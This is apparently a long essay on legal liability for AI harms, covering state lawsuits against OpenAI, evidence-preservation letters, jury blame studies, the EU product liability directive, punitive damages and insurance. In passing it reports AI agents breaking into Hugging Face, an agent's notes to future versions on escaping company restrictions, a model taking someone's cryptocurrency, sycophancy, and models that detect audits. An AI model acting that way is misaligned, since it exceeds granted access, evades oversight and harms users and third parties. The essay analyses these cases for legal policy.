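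On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text, but each filed in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main allegation is that OpenAI claimed without good reason that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and both accusations closely resemble those against Meta. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims.

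On their main claim, consumer protection, the states generally have to show only that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. They do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as the Raine family must. As in the states' tobacco suits, the company also cannot blame the plaintiff's habits or medical history, because the plaintiff is a state.

### Securing the records before suing

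Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told the company to preserve eleven kinds of material. They included everything about:

- the breach itself, when OpenAI discovered it, and any internal investigation;
- the unreleased model that took part in it;
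- earlier cases of its models getting into computer systems without permission;
- notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape the company's restrictions;
- complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing.

The attorneys general warned of penalties for spoliation, which means destroying or losing evidence one had a duty to keep. They also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the kind of hacking test that led to the breach until it could show it can run such tests safely. Stopping the tests has a drawback, because developers also use them to learn what their models can do.

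A company may normally delete old records routinely. Under American law, it must usually start keeping them once it should expect a lawsuit, and lawyers often argue later about when that was. After receiving this letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect one. If it then lost the records, a judge could penalise it and might tell a jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company. For electronic records, federal courts allow that instruction only if the company destroyed them on purpose.

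Such a letter is meant to prevent events like British American Tobacco's "spring clean" of 1986. The risk with AI is greater in one respect, because the evidence includes the model. If OpenAI deleted the unreleased model, no expert could run it again to see how it behaved. The request covers all materials "relating in any way" to that model, which arguably includes a working copy.

Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), dated 24 August, says Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. An attorney general can issue this kind of subpoena before filing a lawsuit, whereas Minnesota got the tobacco companies' files only after it had sued.

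Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter, and Iowa's suit has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. The whole sequence took three months, but it depended on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion, since nobody can tell a company to keep records of an unknown harm.

### A case built on public warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court to block them from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

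Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on public statements by the companies and their executives, so the groups did not need a paralegal to smuggle out documents. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. It also cites a stock market filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems but keep building them.

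California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under it, only an order to stop the practice or return money. An order to stop suits these groups, because they want to prevent a disaster that no company could pay for. They do not have to identify a victim or prove what caused an injury. But a private plaintiff must itself have lost money or property because of the practice, and the companies will probably argue that the groups have not.

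The public warnings are also weaker evidence than a tobacco company's private admission that nicotine is addictive, which was about a product it was already selling. An executive who says that AI could be catastrophic is mostly talking about future systems and the whole industry. He has not admitted that his company's current model is unsafe, and he can say that he gave the warning because he takes the danger seriously. A judge may also think that halting an industry is a decision for Congress. If frank warnings become the basis of lawsuits, lawyers will advise executives to give fewer of them.

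### Why these cases came so soon

The families who sued over deaths and shootings knew about them immediately and could name the product they blamed. Smokers could also name their brand, but they fell ill decades after they started smoking.

The families also had transcripts of the conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after using ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI in October 2026. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A lawyer can search the full text of these sessions and count the words, whereas Clarence Borel had only his memory to rely on.

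The defence can use the same text. OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's chat history for its claim that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Although the history records what ChatGPT wrote, it can't establish what he would have done without the chatbot.

Plaintiffs may also get internal documents earlier than smokers did. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that courts have started to ask whether particular features of a program work like parts of an ordinary product, such as warnings or safety mechanisms. A plaintiff who gets past the first stage on this basis can demand records of design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even if the company eventually wins. Plaintiffs in the first wave of tobacco cases seldom obtained comparable records.

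### Whom jurors blame

If these cases reach juries, the companies may benefit from people's tendency to blame the machine. In *Cipollone*, jurors put 80% of the responsibility on the smoker. In an AI case, jurors could also blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay damages because it is not a legal person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deletes a business's data after the man running the server has ignored two emails telling him to make backups. The experiment had three phases:

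1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

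In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one of them. They did so most often when the company had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and gave the company no separate blame, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

In the second phase, the company usually did not receive all the blame previously assigned to the AI. In 71 of the 97 answers that had included such blame (73%), a noticeable part of it went to the victim, the user or both.

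Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript show how this works. All of them began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI:

| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, which is how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. The third increased the shares of the victim and the user and reduced the company's. If a court deducted the victim's share of the fault from $100,000 in damages, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's division and $75,000 under the third's.

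Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If proportional increases like the second participant's do not count as leakage, the rate falls from 73% to 27% (26 of 95 answers). The lower figure is the better guide to whether people favour the company, because the higher one is based on the assumption that the company ought to absorb everything. Some shifts may also be ordinary inconsistency between answers to two nearly identical questions. The participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing lawyers or arguing with other jurors.

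The third phase tested whether people bend their findings to help a victim. Under some states' rules, a victim who is half to blame gets nothing. Participants who knew about such a threshold moved the victim's fault across it in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without thresholds. One participant who did so lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the same reasons.

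Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from the company even if jurors put most of the fault on a user with no money. They acknowledge that this would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. This is a serious limit for chatbots, because the user and the victim are often the same person. If the woman who misread her medicine dose sued, any blame that jurors shifted from the chatbot to her as the user would reduce her compensation.

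### Has anyone sued over a slow, untraced harm?

No case so far directly tests liability for a slowly building harm that nobody has traced. The families' suits each start with a known death or injury, and the nonprofits' suit is mainly about a disaster that has not happened.

The state suits come closest. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, their tendency to flatter and agree with users, as evidence that the company manipulates people into depending on it. The states also mention dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. A chatbot that endorses users' mistakes could harm many people in these ways without any of them knowing. Because the states rely on consumer protection law, they might win without finding those people.

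Even so, a win for the states would not settle much about hidden misalignment, because sycophancy was already well known when they sued. To use the same approach against an undiscovered disposition, a state would have to show that a company had called its model safe without an adequate basis. This is possible, since in many states a claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it, but somebody would still need a reason to investigate.

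The social media litigation also shows that suits over a widely spread harm can fail. In November 2026, only three months after Meta settled with the attorneys general, a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts over children's mental health. It agreed with a lower court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The districts were in roughly the position of a government that pays for a harm spread across thousands of people.

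The short gaps between injury and lawsuit also reflect a selection effect, because people can sue within months only over injuries they notice within months. An insulation worker who broke his leg on a building site in 1950 could have claimed compensation that year, but his quick claim would have been no evidence about the asbestos in his lungs.

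## What would bring liability for hidden misalignment forward, and what would it still miss?

Several measures would let people injured by an AI system sue sooner or with less evidence, and others would make developers pay before anyone is hurt. One, the European Union's new product liability law, takes effect on 9 December 2026. Nearly all work only if somebody notices that something is wrong.

| Proposal | Obstacle it reduces | What it depends on |
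| --- | --- | --- |
| European product liability law | Proving a defect and causation; getting the company's records | A victim who suspects the product |
| Letting serious misbehaviour count as evidence of carelessness | Proving negligence | Misbehaviour that people can recognise |
| Very large punitive damages after small incidents | Catastrophes too big to compensate | A small incident that comes to light first |
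| Compulsory insurance | Companies that cannot pay, or would pay decades later | Insurers who can estimate the risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Evidence held inside the company | An employee who knows |
| Safety rules that apply before any harm | Victims who never sue | Officials or auditors who can find the problem |

### The European directive

The new law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces one from 1985. It covers only products that reach the European market from 9 December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol three weeks before that date, so the model stays under the old law unless the company modifies it substantially. This gap should close quickly because developers replace their models so often.

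The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. The directive's explanatory recitals name AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers, even when customers use the system over the internet. They also exclude "information", such as the contents of an e-book, from what counts as a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine is information too. The defect is probably better seen as lying in the software that produced the answer, but no court has yet had the chance to decide.

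A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for that behaviour, and cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger or having customers sign away their claims. A court may also treat a product as defective if another product in the same production series has already been proved defective. All copies of an AI model are alike, so if one customer proves a defect, everyone else who used that model might be able to rely on that proof.

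Suppose the woman who misread her medicine dose lives in France, and researchers later find that her chatbot tended to agree with users who were wrong. The directive would help her in several ways:

- Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. If it fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective.
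- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If the product is defective and her injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works inside.

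The developer can rebut each presumption. Even so, a rule that penalizes non-disclosure by presuming a defect would have shortened the sixteen months Minnesota's lawyers spent fighting over the tobacco companies' document indexes.

The time limits could bar claims over misalignment that stays hidden for years. A victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. She also faces a final deadline of ten years after the product reached the market, extended to 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. The woman's kidneys failed after two years, so if researchers exposed the chatbot's disposition twelve years after its release, she would probably be too late, because the extension depends on when the injury appears, and only its cause had stayed hidden.

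The directive also gives developers a defence well suited to hidden misalignment. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was on the market and under its control could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an AI investigator with the right tool usually identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users, so a developer would struggle to show that this habit was undiscoverable. The defence might cover a subtler disposition. Member states may remove it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies doing so.

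The directive does not cover many AI harms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves, so a job applicant whom a biased hiring system always ranked slightly too low would have to claim under another law. Companies, including Hugging Face, cannot claim under the directive. It also does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

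### Misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness

American plaintiffs will probably have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI developers if they see the technology as socially useful. The evidence of carelessness is mostly in the developer's own files and takes an expert to interpret.

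Ramakrishnan proposes that serious misbehaviour by a model should be enough to let a case reach a jury, without other evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests defining serious misbehaviour either as conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself would qualify, as would one that assures a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to murder him. The plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation, and the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

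The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it. Ramakrishnan expects most such plaintiffs could eventually find other evidence, so the main gain is that they could sue without paying for a long search and could settle for more. They would also depend less on expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because many specialists used to work for the developers, own their shares or need their permission to study the models. The tobacco companies won for decades by making cases too expensive to continue, so cheaper proof would help plaintiffs a lot.

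Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend negligence law by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs. Under existing law, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. The European directive does not close this gap.

His malfunction rule suits conspicuous failures. It would do little for the woman with the wrong dose, because a chatbot that agrees with one mistaken user has done nothing that looks like a crime. She has only her own conversations, and the misbehaviour becomes obvious only when somebody compares thousands from different users.

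### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

A company that tests its product and finds a danger creates evidence for the people who sue it. The results may help prove causation, and they show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries about this more for AI than for other products because society relies heavily on AI developers to understand the risks.

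The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If criminals attack a hospital using a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may record the attack. If the criminals downloaded the model instead, the victims may never learn which model was used. Releasing a model for download can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk even when it increases the danger to the public.

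The tobacco record supports the part of this warning about disclosure, since one of the industry's own scientists wrote that fear of liability was behind its denials. But the industry published its denials in January 1954, two months before the first smoker sued. Fear of losing customers was evidently reason enough to keep quiet, and lawsuits gave the industry more reason to do so.

The evidence that liability stopped the companies from *investigating* is weaker. They kept studying smoking, but moved some of the work to Germany and put some under lawyers' control. That made the results harder for smokers to obtain, though someone in the industry still had them.

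OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence against the warning. Fifteen attorneys general had told it to preserve evidence, and it had every reason to expect lawsuits, but it still searched its old records and published 19 cases of misbehaviour. But one company's behaviour after a very public breach does not show much about what developers do when nobody is watching.

Courts can also give companies less reason to stay ignorant of their products' dangers. *Borel* required manufacturers to test their products and presumed that they knew what researchers had published. That presumption worked because outsiders could study asbestos without the manufacturers' permission. Outsiders can study a private AI model only as far as its developer allows, so there may be little published research that a court could presume the developer knew.

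Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could require extra damages when a developer loses a case and did not take reasonable steps to find and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not obtained an outside evaluation. These penalties would give a developer a reason to look for harm, but only if it thinks a victim might win in court. He doubts that any change to the liability rules could fully remove the incentive not to look.

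### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, sees a much larger role for liability than Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who had described it as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability addresses the central problem directly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises his framework, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and an unusual use of punitive damages.

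Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that ordinary damages cannot deter losses that would bankrupt the developer. He would have courts award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when the same danger causes a smaller injury. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

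In the simplified example from earlier, a developer is worth $500 billion and its model has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The developer expects to pay $500 million for $10 billion of expected harm, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $9.5 billion.

Now suppose the same fault has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller incident that the victims can prove. An AI agent sabotages a hospital's computers, say, and does $20 million of damage. The court awards the hospital $20 million in compensation and adds punitive damages:

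punitive damages = uncollectable expected harm / chance of a provable smaller incident

That is $9.5 billion divided by 0.1, or $95 billion. Before release, the developer faces a 10% chance of owing this sum, so its expected payment is $9.5 billion, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. It has to pay for the risk even if the catastrophe never happens.

The scheme weakens quickly if smaller incidents are unlikely to come to light:

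| Chance of a provable smaller incident | Punitive damages needed | Developer's expected payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $95 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $950 billion, of which it can pay at most $500 billion | $5.5 billion |
| None | No case in which to award them | $0.5 billion |

Weil accepts this limit, writing in a piece for LawAI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would be in the last row of the table.

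A developer might also respond by preventing only the small harms that serve as warnings. It could train its model never to touch a hospital's computers without changing the underlying disposition, which would remove the lawsuit but leave the danger. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes making the award depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right test, but a court would need good evidence to apply it. The court would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high.

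American law would also make such an award difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and an honest developer surprised by its model's behavior has shown neither. The award in the example is also 4,750 times the hospital's compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not change the constitutional limit.

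### Would strict liability help?

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether developers should be liable even when they have not been careless. Weil argues that negligence law fails when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that not releasing the model can count as a precaution. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but a jury might hesitate to find a developer negligent for releasing a widely used model when every competitor's model poses the same danger.

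His main objection to strict liability is that the developer would have to pay for all the harm an AI model causes, even though the model also brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability might therefore hold back useful capabilities, such as finding security flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers.

He has a separate worry about developers that could not pay for a disaster. Like Shavell, he points out that negligence law gives such a company more reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. Adding up his figures gives these totals:

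| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster | Developer's cost plus expected payments, strict liability | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, because that is cheapest for the company. If negligence law required the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing more, rather than buy the basic programme, be found negligent and expect to lose $60 million. But if the law required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would still choose the basic one. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, then, the incentive from negligence is large enough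 only for the advanced programme, although he writes that it is significant for either of the better ones.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A developer that must buy insurance pays for the risk every year, instead of decades later or never. That removes two weaknesses of late liability, the long delay and the company's limited assets, but only if the premium reflects the danger.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its model. Since 1957, American law has combined private insurance for nuclear plants with a cap on what their operators can owe. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for a defined class of critical incidents, shield everyone else in the supply chain from liability, and require insurance up to a cap well above what a developer could pay alone. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would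 lead companies to scale back their activity rather than take more care.

If the yearly chance of a claim that reached the cap were one in a thousand, the premium would have to be at least $200 million. A precaution that halved the chance would be worth $100 million a year to the developer, starting immediately. Insurance might also restrain the companies that most underestimate the danger, which are likely to build fastest, because their premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate instead of their own.

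Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, as they did in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants' liability to the public, sends engineers to inspect the plants. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects them too. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

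The comparison with nuclear reactors is weaker for hidden misalignment. A reactor's valves do not behave differently when an inspector checks them. An AI insurer would rely on the same kinds of tests as the developer, so a model that can detect tests could mislead both. The premium would then be low, and the developer would have little reason to look further.

The possible losses may also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, as Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of November 2026. A cap makes insurance possible, but a $200 billion cap would cover only 2% of a $10 trillion loss. Trout would leave the uninsurable part to the government, and he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

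### The case against expansive liability

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks the United States has already tried to improve safety through liability and failed. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes how judges and scholars expanded product liability in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly without a vote in any legislature. He blames the change for soaring litigation costs, vaccine manufacturers leaving the American market, and medical malpractice premiums rising 30% a year from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. He compares the system to a casino for plaintiffs, in which a few win fortunes and most get nothing.

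Ball's leading example is the weedkiller Roundup. A California jury awarded a groundskeeper with cancer $289 million, reduced to $21 million on appeal, although the federal environmental regulator considered the product unlikely to cause cancer. Ball asks why juries should overrule experts. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. But his concern about causation is reasonable, and the talc litigation supports it. Johnson & Johnson offered $5.5 billion to end claims that rested mostly on weak evidence that talc causes ovarian cancer.

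Most smokers and lead-poisoned children lost or never sued, even where the evidence was strong. The histories of tobacco, asbestos and lead paint therefore suggest that the casino-like outcomes of litigation are as much a reason to make proof easier and more consistent as to reduce liability. The European presumptions may do this.

Ball suggests relying mainly on contracts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. AI systems could negotiate terms for each customer, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital less. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. He also considers milder compromises, in which developers that follow a regulator's standards or industry best practice are largely safe from lawsuits.

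A reader replied under the essay that contracts do not settle what happens to bystanders. If a careless developer injures someone who never dealt with it, either the victim bears the loss or the developer compensates them, and the developer could have prevented the injury more easily. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a bystander has no say in the terms. Hidden misalignment adds another difficulty, because Ball recommends contracts for *foreseeable* harms, and two parties cannot sensibly price a disposition that neither knows about.

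Ball is closer to Ramakrishnan than to Weil on catastrophes. He thinks liability deters them only weakly, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses, and he excludes catastrophes from his contract system. He and Ramakrishnan wrote together in 2025 that helping the public understand the risks was arguably the main task of AI regulation.

### Employees and rules that apply first

Merrell Williams had to smuggle Brown & Williamson's papers out of a law office, and the firm sued him for it. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, gives some AI staff a safer route. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities, and developers may not punish them for it. Such reports could bring evidence out years before a lawsuit would. But the law protects a fairly narrow group, and a chatbot endorsing wrong medicine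 doses might not be a large enough danger to count. An employee also has to know of the problem, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had read the reasoning in which its model decided that somebody else's cryptocurrency was abandoned.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require the largest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Such rules can be enforced without a victim and even if the developer could never pay for the harm, which are the conditions under which Shavell favoured regulation over liability. His main argument for liability was that companies may know more than officials do, which is certainly true of AI. Mandatory disclosure and independent audits would narrow that gap and, like court-ordered medical monitoring, make the company pay for tests before anyone is hurt.

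Ramakrishnan has moved towards this view. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and tort law was the better tool. He now thinks prior regulation is urgent, because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear. He would keep tort law as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the industry.

The two approaches can also strengthen each other. Under the European directive, a product that broke a relevant safety rule is presumed defective, and the recitals apply this presumption to products that lack legally required logs. A rule on record-keeping could therefore help a victim years later, even if no official ever enforced it.

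### What stays out of reach

An auditor can look for a hidden disposition before it harms anyone, but may not find it. Even with the better tool, the *AuditBench* investigator missed the deferential models in more than a third of its attempts, although it knew that each model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find. A report that missed the disposition could reassure the regulator and lower the insurance premium. If the disposition came to light years later, the developer could cite the report as evidence that nobody could have discovered it earlier.

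A law can require repeated audits with better tools, which would improve the odds of finding hidden misalignment earlier. But the law cannot make anyone pay damages for an injury that still appears to be due to chance.

If a loss would destroy the developer or the courts, the threat of a judgment can only work beforehand. That threat can also make things worse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more damage than it can pay for and is waiting for trial. Its best chance of survival may be to release something more powerful and more dangerous, because success could earn enough to pay the claims and another disaster would cost it nothing extra. A regulator could stop that release, but a court hearing the case three years later would be too late.
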